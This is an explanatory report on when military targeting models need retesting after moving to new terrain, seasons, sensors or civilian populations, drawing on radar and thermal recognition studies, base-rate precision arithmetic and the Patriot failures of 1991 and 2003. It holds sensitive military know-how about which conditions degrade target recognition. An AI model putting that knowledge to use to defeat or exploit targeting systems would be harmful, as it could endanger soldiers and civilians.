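# When a New Operating Environment Requires Retesting a Weapon's Targeting Model

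## What does it mean to validate a targeting model, and why can the result expire?

A targeting model is software that recognises objects in sensor data so that a weapon, or the person using it, can decide what to strike. Armed forces test such models before using them, and the tests produce figures such as how many of the tanks in a set of images the model found and how many tractors it mistook for tanks. Each test uses a particular sensor over particular ground in a particular season, but armed forces also fight in other conditions. If a force takes a model that did well in the desert into wooded country in winter, the old figures may no longer describe its performance, even though the software has not changed. Engineers use the term revalidation for testing a model again in new conditions. It is difficult to say when revalidation should be compulsory.

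A targeting model takes in images or radar returns and outputs a position and a label, usually with a confidence score. *FDCT* (2025), a paper on combining sensors, uses datasets including DSIAC, a public collection of 340,200 visible-light frames and 174,600 mid-wave infrared frames. The frames show ten classes of vehicle, from a pickup to the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. Other models use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides target recognition in SAR images into two stages. Detection locates regions of a large scene that may contain a target, and classification then assigns each region to a category, such as "oil tanker".

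A targeting model's label falls well short of a decision to attack. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single class, "vehicle", to test models built on civilian data. Even a correct label from such a model doesn't distinguish a tank from a bus, so people or other software have to supply the rest of the information needed for a decision. Under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may find, rank and point out possible targets as long as an operator decides which to engage. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It may therefore act on a wrong label without the human check that a semi-autonomous weapon requires.

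### Training and testing

Programmers code the decision logic of conventional software by hand, whereas AI-enabled systems derive theirs from patterns in training data, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational testing. To train a model to recognize a T-72, developers don't write rules for what the tank looks like. They gather labeled examples and choose an objective function, a number that measures how good the model's answers are. A learning algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to improve that number. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation. Because an inspector can't tell from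 the parameters what the model will do with a tank under snow, someone has to test it on tanks under snow.

Developers therefore commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of their examples as a test set that plays no part in training. They use part of the remainder as a "validation set" to check the model's progress and tune the settings of the learning algorithm, but a good result on that set is not validation in the sense used here. If all of these sets come from the same population of images, such as the same flights over the same range, a high test score may show only that the model handles similar images. For this reason, the Department of Defense manual also calls for an independent test set, which testers do not share with the developers and which includes examples unlike the training data. This set can include only the unfamiliar conditions that testers thought of and could find or simulate.

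The scores include recall, the share of real targets that the model finds; precision, the share of its target labels that are correct; and the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets that it wrongly labels as targets. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when targets are rare. The guidebook's example is a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

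### Verification and validation

NASA's systems engineering handbook draws a standard distinction between verification and validation. Verification shows that a product meets its requirements, which are the "shall" statements in its specification. Validation shows that the product "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment". Suppose a specification requires a model to find nine in ten armoured vehicles in daylight images of open ground. A test on such images can verify the model. Validation would have to test whether the model is useful to a brigade that fights at night on the edge of a town, and it may not be, even though the contractor delivered exactly what the contract required.

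The Department of Defense guidebook applies the distinction between verification and validation to data. Verifying a dataset means checking that it is correct, well formatted, large enough and free of tampering. Validating it means checking that it suits the mission. The data should cover realistic inputs, its labels should include every category that matters, and objects should appear in it about as often as they will in the field, and alongside the same kinds of objects. Accreditation, a further step, means determining which other missions the data would suit. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, there was no official guidance on how to meet the department's requirements for validating such data, and no published procedure for validating the models either.

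When a force moves to a new theatre, its targeting model remains verified because the specification has not changed and the model still meets it. But the validation may no longer hold, because the model was validated for use in the environment the force has left.

The same holds for any single test score. In an invented example, a model finds 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 60 percent of vehicles under trees. On a test set where nine in ten vehicles stand in the open, its recall is 91.5 percent. In a wooded country where nine in ten stand under trees, its recall is 63.5 percent. Both figures are correct, because recall depends on where the vehicles are as well as on the model. A tester who had recorded the two rates separately could calculate the second figure without a new test. But if the new country has snow and the test set had none, the tester has no rate for snow from which to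 calculate the model's recall there.

For older weapons whose physics they understood, testers could describe the range of operating conditions, test at some points, and infer performance at the points between. According to the guidebook, no theory justifies such inferences for machine learning, where small changes in input can produce large changes in output and extreme errors are not unusual far from the training data. It adds that model quality "does not exist in a vacuum". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. A model can therefore keep its recall in a new place and still be of little help there.

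### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines the forms of shift by which of three quantities changes. With x as the sensor data and y as the correct label, these are P(x), how often each kind of input occurs; P(y), how often each kind of object occurs; and P(y|x), the probability that a given input has a given correct label.

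In a **covariate shift**, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same, so P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Changes in brightness and contrast are simple causes. A military example is a change in viewing angle. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) deliberately varies this angle, using radar images of military vehicles at a depression angle of 17 degrees for training and 15, 30 and 45 degrees for testing. The vehicle types are the same throughout.

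In a **label shift**, the mix of objects changes but each kind of object looks the same as before. P(y) changes, while P(x|y), the range of appearances for a given object, does not. Medical researchers also call this prevalence shift or prior probability shift, as *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes. The mix was extreme in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot air defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to a 2004 U.S. Army statement, while coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties, or over 4,500 for every missile. Patriots also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, generally attributed the shootdowns to the difficulty of tracking a single missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft, according to Fox News' *Patriot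 Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. When real targets become this rare, a larger share of a system's target labels will be wrong even if its error rates stay the same.

A **concept shift** is a change in what an appearance means, or formally in P(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. In an example from the survey of medical imaging, a hazy pattern on a chest X-ray might have been labeled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 afterwards. Similarly, a model that marks T-72 tanks as hostile will mislabel an ally's T-72s when that ally joins the fight, even if the images look the same. If the model only reports "T-72", it is still right, and anyone who still reads "T-72" as "enemy" is making the mistake. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest form of dataset shift for any model that learns from examples, because the change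 happens outside anything the model could have learned, and no method can be robust to arbitrary changes of meaning.

Real deployments mix these forms. A change of operating domain can alter both the inputs and the labels. The guidebook's list of causes includes new missions and an adversary's response to US tactics.

A validation result can expire without any obvious sign. Averaging a model's confidence scores is an obvious way to estimate how often it is right in the field, where nobody has the correct labels, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analyses this family of methods for radar and concludes that they tend to overestimate performance under distribution shift, which is when a warning would be useful. Another approach compares recent inputs with the training and test data. This requires instruments to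 record inputs and outputs, and the Department of Defense guidebook points out that no single mission needs them. Comparing inputs also cannot detect a change in what they mean if they look the same as before, as with the ally's tanks.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the air base there never engaged the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software.

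The Army had wanted the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. A battery would stay in one place for only a few hours at a time to escape detection. In the Gulf, Patriots generally sat in permanent positions and faced Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5. By 25 February, the battery at Dhahran had run continuously for over 100 hours.

When a Patriot's radar picks up an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The computer then processes radar returns from a small region around that point, called the range gate, and ignores returns from outside it. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and can fire.

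The prediction needs an accurate time. The computer counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and to convert the count to seconds it multiplied by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has no finite expansion, much as one third has none in decimal, and the Patriot's 24-bit registers cut it short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), reconstructed the stored value as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), too small by about one part in a million. The error in the converted time is therefore the running time multiplied by 2⁻²⁰. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, that comes to 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.3433 seconds, exactly the figure in the report by GAO, whose other entries follow the same rule:

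| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are a little less certain than the times. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second, but at the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere in the report, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. Skeel says only "more than half a kilometer". The difference doesn't affect the outcome, because Patriot officials told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. That happens after about 20 hours, and the battery had been running for five times as long.

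Skeel saw that the rounding error usually blamed for the Patriot's failure could not explain it alone. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times carry the same error, subtraction removes almost all of it. But during the war, programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot cope with fast ballistic missiles, and they had missed some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the full error of 0.3433 seconds went into the prediction. The software change made for a new threat became fatal because the system was also being used in a new way, at a fixed site for days on end.

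On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours of operation. The Israelis had fitted data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had declined to do the same because they feared it could shut the systems down. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was not typical, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. At the measured rate, the shift would reach 50 percent, enough to cause failure, after 20 hours. On 21 February the office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. Switching the system off and on again would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26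 February, the day after the attack.

A correct range gate would have given the battery only a chance of hitting the Scud, since, as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The Patriot of 1991 also contained no machine learning. It ran conventional software on a computer of 1970s design, so there was no training data for conditions to shift away from. Test results that hold in one set of conditions and lapse in another are a problem older than machine learning, and the Patriot's case was easier in one respect. Once someone had the Israeli data, they could describe the fault with a formula and use it to calculate the safe running time. There is no such formula for a neural network that begins to miss tanks under snow.

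### What a revalidation rule must settle

Any rule for revalidation has to define what counts as a change. A rule based only on software versions would have covered the Patriot's six wartime modifications but not the 100 hours of continuous running. The Department of Defense directive uses a broader definition for autonomous weapons that have already passed its senior review, the approval that certain autonomous weapons need from top Pentagon officials. It includes changes to algorithms, missions, operational environments, target sets and expected enemy countermeasures.

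The rule must also specify how large a change has to be before retesting is required. Under the directive, the test is whether the modified weapon would "substantially differ" from the approved one so as to fall outside the scope of the approval, but the directive gives no figure. Setting one is hard because almost any two sets of field data differ when examined closely, and a rule that required new tests for every detectable difference would make testing endless. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a classifier to tell one week's road-test scenarios for self-driving cars from another's. It was right 53.4 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The difference was real, but the researchers caution that a detectable shift need not move every performance measure by as much.

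Finally, the rule has to say who must act. In February 1991, the Patriot office in Huntsville had the data and the crew in Dhahran could restart the system, but the office's message to the crew did not say that 20 hours of continuous operation was too long. Under the directive, the military service or agency that owns a weapon is responsible for monitoring, in coordination with the Pentagon's research and operational-test offices, and combatant commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing. Commanders can do this only if they know what the testing covered and the people monitoring for change can reach them before the next engagement.

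## How much do terrain, season, weather and sensor changes degrade a targeting model?

A new operational environment, which the Department of Defense directive treats as a change, differs from the old one in many ways at once. A brigade that leaves a desert range for a northern forest in January encounters different ground, as well as trees and snow, and it may fly its drones lower and with different cameras. To find out which of these differences degrade the model, researchers train it under one condition and test it under another, keeping everything else as constant as they can. They have done this most thoroughly for radar, where they have shared a standard set of images since the 1990s, and least for snow, rain and dust.

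### Radar under standard and extended conditions

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR, the standard set of radar images. It shows ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank, a howitzer and a bulldozer, from every side at a resolution of 0.3 metres. More than half of all studies of target recognition in radar images still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025).

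MSTAR's standard operating condition is an easy test. Developers train a model on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal (its depression angle) and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. In the version that *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* uses, the training and test images even show the same vehicles, with matching serial numbers. Modern networks classify about 99 percent of the test images correctly.

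Under the extended operating conditions, the test images differ from the training images in some important way. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which proposes a network called HDANet, reports eight such tests. Five use real images to test the effect of a steeper depression angle, fewer viewing directions in training, vehicles with different fittings, other versions of the same vehicle, and a different field. The other three simulate two kinds of noise and an obstruction in front of the vehicle.

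Liu and colleagues built a larger dataset, ATRNet-STAR, because MSTAR had become too easy. They flew radars on drones over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain and collected about 97,000 images, each stored in two coordinate systems. Their results compare several kinds of change. The ConvNeXt network was first trained on ordinary photographs, and the SARATR-X network was first trained on radar images. The figures are the percentage of vehicles each network identified correctly. Guessing would score 2.5%.

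| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|
| None intended | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| Radar band, from X to the shorter-wavelength Ku | 88.4 | 89.2 |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2 | 58.1 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1 | 41.2 |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Side of the vehicle in view | 21.1 | 26.4 |
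| Terrain, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 |

The networks in the first row had an advantage because they trained on 68,091 images, compared with 18,600 to 27,700 in the other tests. But the band and terrain tests had training sets of roughly similar size, and their results still differ by about 70 points.

### Viewing angle

In a radar image, a few parts of a vehicle return most of the energy. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* explains that even a small change in the radar's angle can change which parts those are. A truck viewed from slightly higher up can therefore give the model a different pattern of bright points, though a person comparing two photographs would see the same truck.

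On MSTAR, even older methods stayed accurate after a moderate change of angle. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) compares 18 methods trained at 17 degrees to recognise three vehicles, and gives their average accuracy as 98.15 percent at 30 degrees and 76.32 percent at 45. The individual results it lists average slightly less, 96.4 and 73.2 percent, mainly because one method did badly. In 2025, *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* reported 99.74 percent accuracy at 30 degrees on four vehicles, even though its researchers had deliberately mislabelled a fifth of the training images.

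On a harder task, a change of about 13 degrees does much more harm than it did in these results. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from a single depression angle, using the same number of images each time. The networks identified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles at the training angle, but averaged 58 percent at 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 and 26 percent at 45. The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with MSTAR. The four MSTAR vehicles were a tank, a patrol car, a howitzer and an anti-aircraft gun, whereas Shaya's networks had to tell apart 40 civilian models, including 13 cars. A force that only needs to separate tanks from trucks can expect a smaller loss, though neither study measures how much smaller.

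The drop in score per degree also varies. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 41.6 percent at 60. A rule requiring a new test after a fixed number of degrees would therefore be too strict in one part of the range or too lax in another.

Armed forces can reduce the loss by collecting images at the new angle, but Shaya found that doing this for only some vehicles makes the model worse at identifying the others. In one experiment, 30 of the 40 vehicle types had training images at the test angle, while the nearest images of the other ten were 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had images at the test angle. It misidentified 89.5 percent of their images as one of the 30 familiar types. It scored 68.6 percent on the familiar types,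 so a tester who checked only those would have thought the model fairly capable.

### Terrain and background

A change of ground can make a model less accurate even when every vehicle is fully visible, because the model may have learned to recognise the ground. To test this, Shaya blacked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide and no vehicle. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that the grass in MSTAR images can reveal which vehicle was there. The collection details that might explain why are not public.

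This shortcut helps as long as the ground stays the same. Shaya next trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in a city, a factory and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 percent. When Shaya blacked out the surroundings in both the training and test images, accuracy on the new ground rose to 30.8 percent. The misleading background therefore accounts for about eight points of the 74-point loss. Some of the rest may come from ground close to the vehicle, which remained visible. Liu and colleagues also point to buildings and trees that block part of the radar signal, and to echoes from nearby trees that can overlap the vehicle's own.

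A targeting model can lose accuracy even when it moves from one grassy field to another, a much smaller change than from open ground to woodland. The MSTAR images come from grassland in New Mexico, northern Florida and northern Alabama. A-ConvNet, an established network, scored 98.1 percent under the standard condition. In the HDANet paper, it scored 69.1 percent when trained on one field and tested on the other two, even though it had three vehicles to choose from instead of ten. The paper notes that the height, density and water content of grass all affect how it reflects radar. HDANet, which learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, scored 94.8 percent on the same test, so better design can prevent much of this loss. Design has not solved the harder move from open ground to cluttered terrain, where HDANet scored highest of the ten networks that Liu and colleagues tested, at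 33.6 percent.

Background affects detection in thermal video too. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) reports that a detector for infrared video missed 12 percent of drones over water, 22 percent against the sky and 64 percent in scenes with buildings. Building scenes made up 43 percent of its training images, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the higher miss rate.

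### Drone imagery from new places

Studies of detection usually report mean average precision, a score that combines how many objects a model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the objects. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues trained a vehicle detector on three public sets of thermal images taken from drones. The detector scored 63.3 out of 100 on new images from the same three sets. It scored 50.8 on a fourth set with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on a fifth, for which the drones flew 5 to 20 metres above the ground instead of mostly 40 to 120.

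The last figure overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the fifth set is harder in itself. When the researchers added real thermal images from each new set to the training data, the scores rose to 67.5 on the fourth and 52.3 on the fifth. By that measure, unfamiliarity had lowered the scores by about 17 and 27 points. Part of the drop was unrelated to heat, since adding ordinary colour photographs of the new places, converted to grey, to the training data recovered about eight points on each set. Synthetic thermal images generated from those photographs recovered more, but the researchers used real thermal images for every test.

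Thermal images also depend on the time of day. A vehicle and the ground around it warm and cool at different rates, and when they reach the same temperature, called thermal crossover, the vehicle is hard to distinguish from the background. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 38 percent of drones without crossover and 65 percent with it. They could not fully separate crossover from other features of the scenes, such as the background, so it may not account for the whole 27-point difference. In thermal inversion, an object that was warmer than the ground becomes cooler, so bright and dark swap in the image. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) found that both effects, as well as a change of region, notably hurt models that label the parts of a thermal scene. Developers can prepare a model for inversion by swapping bright and dark in some training images,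 as Eker and colleagues did, but this does not help with crossover, which removes the contrast between object and background.

### The sensor and its processing

Lenhard and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on one thermal camera's images works with another camera. A FLIR and an InfraTec camera had recorded the same drone flights at a harbour and a university campus. The researchers trained one detector on each camera's harbour images and tested both detectors on the campus images. On the InfraTec campus images, the detector trained on InfraTec images scored 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the one trained on FLIR images scored 0.459. On the FLIR campus images, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.614 for the InfraTec-trained detector and 0.625 for the FLIR-trained one. So if a force replaces camera A with camera B and its model still works, that is no evidence that a model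 trained on B will work with A.

A third detector was trained on a separate collection of images from other sites. It scored 0.747 on test images from that collection and 0.751 on the FLIR's campus images, although both the site and the camera were new to it. On the InfraTec's images of the same flights, it scored 0.543. It missed 60 percent of the drones with the FLIR and 93 percent with the InfraTec. The comparison is imperfect because the cameras had different viewpoints and fields of view, but here the choice of camera mattered far more than the move to a new site.

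A change in how a camera processes images can degrade a targeting model because the model receives only the processed numbers. A thermal sensor typically measures heat on a scale of 4,096 to 65,536 levels, which the camera then reduces to 256 shades of grey. Most cameras adjust this conversion for each frame according to what is in view, so a vehicle whose temperature hasn't changed can look lighter or darker when something hot enters the picture. In one recording, the contrast shifted abruptly and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. Some cameras also sharpen edges, and compression blurs or distorts them. A drone that covers fewer than 8 by 8 pixels has little detail to lose, and the detector missed about 70 percent of drones that small. A new processing step alters every image wherever the camera is, whereas a move to a new country may leave many vehicles looking much the same.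 A software update could introduce such a step without any change of hardware.

Sensor changes do not always degrade a model this much. In the radar tests by Liu and colleagues, switching bands lowered the two networks' scores by only seven or eight points. The drop may have been small because both bands had the same bandwidth and similar resolution, and the images went through the same processing. In the 2020 survey, most methods likewise stayed near 95 percent on MSTAR images at resolutions from 0.3 to 0.7 metres.

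The effect of sensor ageing is harder to judge because none of these studies follows one sensor through years of service. The nearest substitute is simulated noise, which at the strongest level in the HDANet tests cut A-ConvNet's accuracy from 98 to 71 percent and HDANet's from almost 100 to 93 percent. A real sensor may fail in other ways. For example, thermal cameras drift as their temperature changes and correct themselves by briefly closing a shutter, which interrupts the picture and alters its noise.

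### Snow, weather and dust

The best-known figure for snow comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to the Kyiv Independent's account of a 2024 Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow.

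These numbers have two possible explanations, with different implications for revalidation. Snow may hide tanks, in which case soldiers would do worse too and more training might help the model little. Or the model may have seen too few snowy images, in which case new data could recover much of the loss. Human scores on the snowy images would help to decide between the two, but the figures as relayed include none. They also omit the number of images, the type of sensor and the rate of false alarms. Later writing on Maven has dealt more with its use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes vision models that label possible targets in live satellite and drone video. It cites Manson as reporting that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

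The main public datasets can't fill the gap. MSTAR shows vehicles on grass, and ATRNet-STAR covers five kinds of terrain but not snow. According to *YOLOatr* (2025), the US Army's thermal images in the DSIAC collection are the largest public set of their kind and show vehicles in a desert, by day and night, at distances of 1 to 5 kilometres. The largest collection that Lenhard and colleagues used covers several seasons and some fog, but they broke down their results on it by background and heat contrast, not by season or weather.

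There is even less evidence on how rain and dust affect accuracy. Radar can form an image in any weather, but wet grass reflects radar differently from dry grass, so rain may still affect a model. Liu and colleagues collected most of their images between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain or snow, so their dataset can't be used to measure the effect of a storm. None of these studies gives a separate figure for dust.

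### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Defense One first reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right about 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent.

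The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in that test. The radar results suggest that the change in angle alone could have caused a drop in accuracy this large, and the results from the two thermal cameras show that a new sensor can seriously reduce accuracy by itself. Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because the account includes no data. It says only that the program had performed well before the change, without giving its accuracy.

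The high confidence fits what Shaya found in 2026, when a network labeled unfamiliar views as vehicles it had been trained on. However, Shaya counted the wrong labels and did not report the network's confidence in them. Simpson's remark is still the only source for the gap between 90 and 25 percent. In 2026, Military Times wrote that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test with data from a second sensor.

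## Which changes in the people and forces present make a model unreliable?

The tests described so far changed the angle, the ground or the camera but mostly kept the vehicles the same. A brigade that moves from a front line into a city also meets a different mix of people and vehicles, with more buses and delivery vans and fewer tanks. It may fight beside an ally with unfamiliar equipment, or against an enemy who has had time to study the model's mistakes. Any of these changes can make a targeting model unreliable. A change in the mix can do so even if the model recognises every kind of object as well as before.

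### Base rate and precision

The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects the model looks at. Call it b, and call the detection rate (or recall) d and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N objects, N × b are targets, and the model correctly labels N × b × d of them. The other N × (1 − b) objects are not targets, and the model wrongly labels N × (1 − b) × f of those. Dividing the correct target labels by all the target labels gives the precision, and N cancels:

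precision = (d × b) ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a model detects 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of other objects. One object in ten is a target near a hypothetical front line, compared with one in 1,000 in a hypothetical city. For every 100 targets present, the model would detect about 95 in either place, but it would also wrongly flag about 9 other objects near the front line and about 999 in the city.

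| | Front line (1 in 10) | City (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 100 |
| Other objects | 900 | 99,900 |
| Targets correctly labelled | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 9 | 999 |
| Precision | 91% | 9% |

The model and its two error rates have not changed, but in the city fewer than 1 in 11 alerts is a real target. To bring precision there back to 91 percent, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) gives an idea of how hard that is in another field. Most machine-learning detectors for computer intrusions still have false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, and the rare exception reaches 1 in 1,000. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a precision of only 49 percent in the city.

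People tend to ignore base rates when they judge results like these, and *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends working with counts instead of percentages, as the table does.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect on real financial data. Its detector scanned US stock-index futures prices for the jumps that follow official economic announcements, and published release dates showed which detections were real. Precision was 100 percent on a set of days that all had announcements and 91 percent on a set where 82 percent of days did. On a third set, where only one day in ten had an announcement, precision was 18.3 percent, close to the 17.7 percent predicted by the formula and far below the 95.5 percent average of the first two sets.

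The detector wrongly accepted about 36 percent of the days without an announcement. The good early results had hidden this because the test included very few such days, which left little chance for a false alarm. A targeting model tested mainly on images of military vehicles could have the same hidden weakness. Huang and colleagues also had to put each set's detection rate into the formula, because those rates ranged from about two-thirds to 90 percent. The formula is reliable only if the error rates stay the same in the new place.

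### Civilian vehicles, dress and habits

A model's false-alarm rate may change in a new civilian population because it is an average over everything there that isn't a target. In a hypothetical example, a model mistakes 0.2 percent of cars and 5 percent of tractors for armoured vehicles. Where one civilian vehicle in six is a tractor and the rest are cars, its false-alarm rate is 1 percent. In a farming district where half are tractors, the rate is 2.6 percent. If one object in 1,000 is a target, the model's precision is 9 percent in the first area and 3.5 percent in the second.

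*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in a five-class dataset. When two rare classes became five times as common, the share of abnormal items that the classifier would wrongly label "normal" rose from 4.5 to 12 percent.

A city may also contain vehicles that the developers never photographed, and the model could mistake them for other vehicles. Shaya's radar network made this kind of error nine times in ten when it was tested on unfamiliar views of ten vehicles.

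The nearest figures for people come from face recognition. According to BusinessDay, a study commissioned by Britain's Home Office found that the false-positive rate in certain settings was 4 percent for Asian faces and 0.04 percent for white faces. A targeting model may not use faces, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for unfamiliar dress or buildings. Still, when error rates for two groups differ by a factor of a hundred, an average across both is not an accurate measure for either group.

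BusinessDay also reports that one in ten of the people whom a targeting system flagged in Gaza was not a combatant. That 90 percent precision applies only to the population in which it was measured. If combatants were a tenth as common among the people screened, the same error rates would give a precision of at most 47 percent.

A change in people's habits can make a model unreliable when the model or its user treats behaviour as evidence. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an imagined city where a river separates a demilitarised zone from friendly territory. An AI assistant reports that a hostile convoy has become a valid target because it has passed certain coordinates. Later a drone finds wounded soldiers, and the assistant reports that there is no valid target. Both judgements depend on where people are and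 what they are doing, which a model trained on the appearance of vehicles can't assess. A model that had learned to associate trucks driving together at night with an army would mistake traders for an army in a region where traders travel that way to avoid the heat. This is a concept shift, since the same picture now has a different meaning.

Moving from a front line to a city can require new tests even if the model, sensor and season stay the same. The old false-alarm rate was measured on whatever civilian traffic there was near the front, so testers have to measure it again on the city's own vehicles and people. If they could trust the old error rates, they would only need to estimate the new base rate and calculate the precision.

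Testers can collect images in different proportions from those in the city and correct the ratio afterwards by sampling. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for software that finds early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. The test set had about seven normal images for every diseased one. The organisers kept all the normal images and repeatedly drew small random samples of the diseased ones, which gave the 100 to 1 ratio that doctors can expect in practice. Several of the 11 entries separated the two kinds of image well overall, but when required to find 90 percent of the diseased images, most had low precision.

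How much precision a force needs depends on how it uses the model's labels. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on its mistake. A precision of 9 percent might be acceptable for a model that suggests where a drone should take a second look, but it would be disastrous for a weapon that fires without a human check. Human checks can also be less reliable in some environments than in others. Jaspers and colleagues cite research showing that people who search images miss a disproportionate share of targets when targets are rare.

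### The Patriot losses of 2003

Friendly forces are also part of the base rate, as shown by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft.

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was beginning its descent on its return to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which an aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

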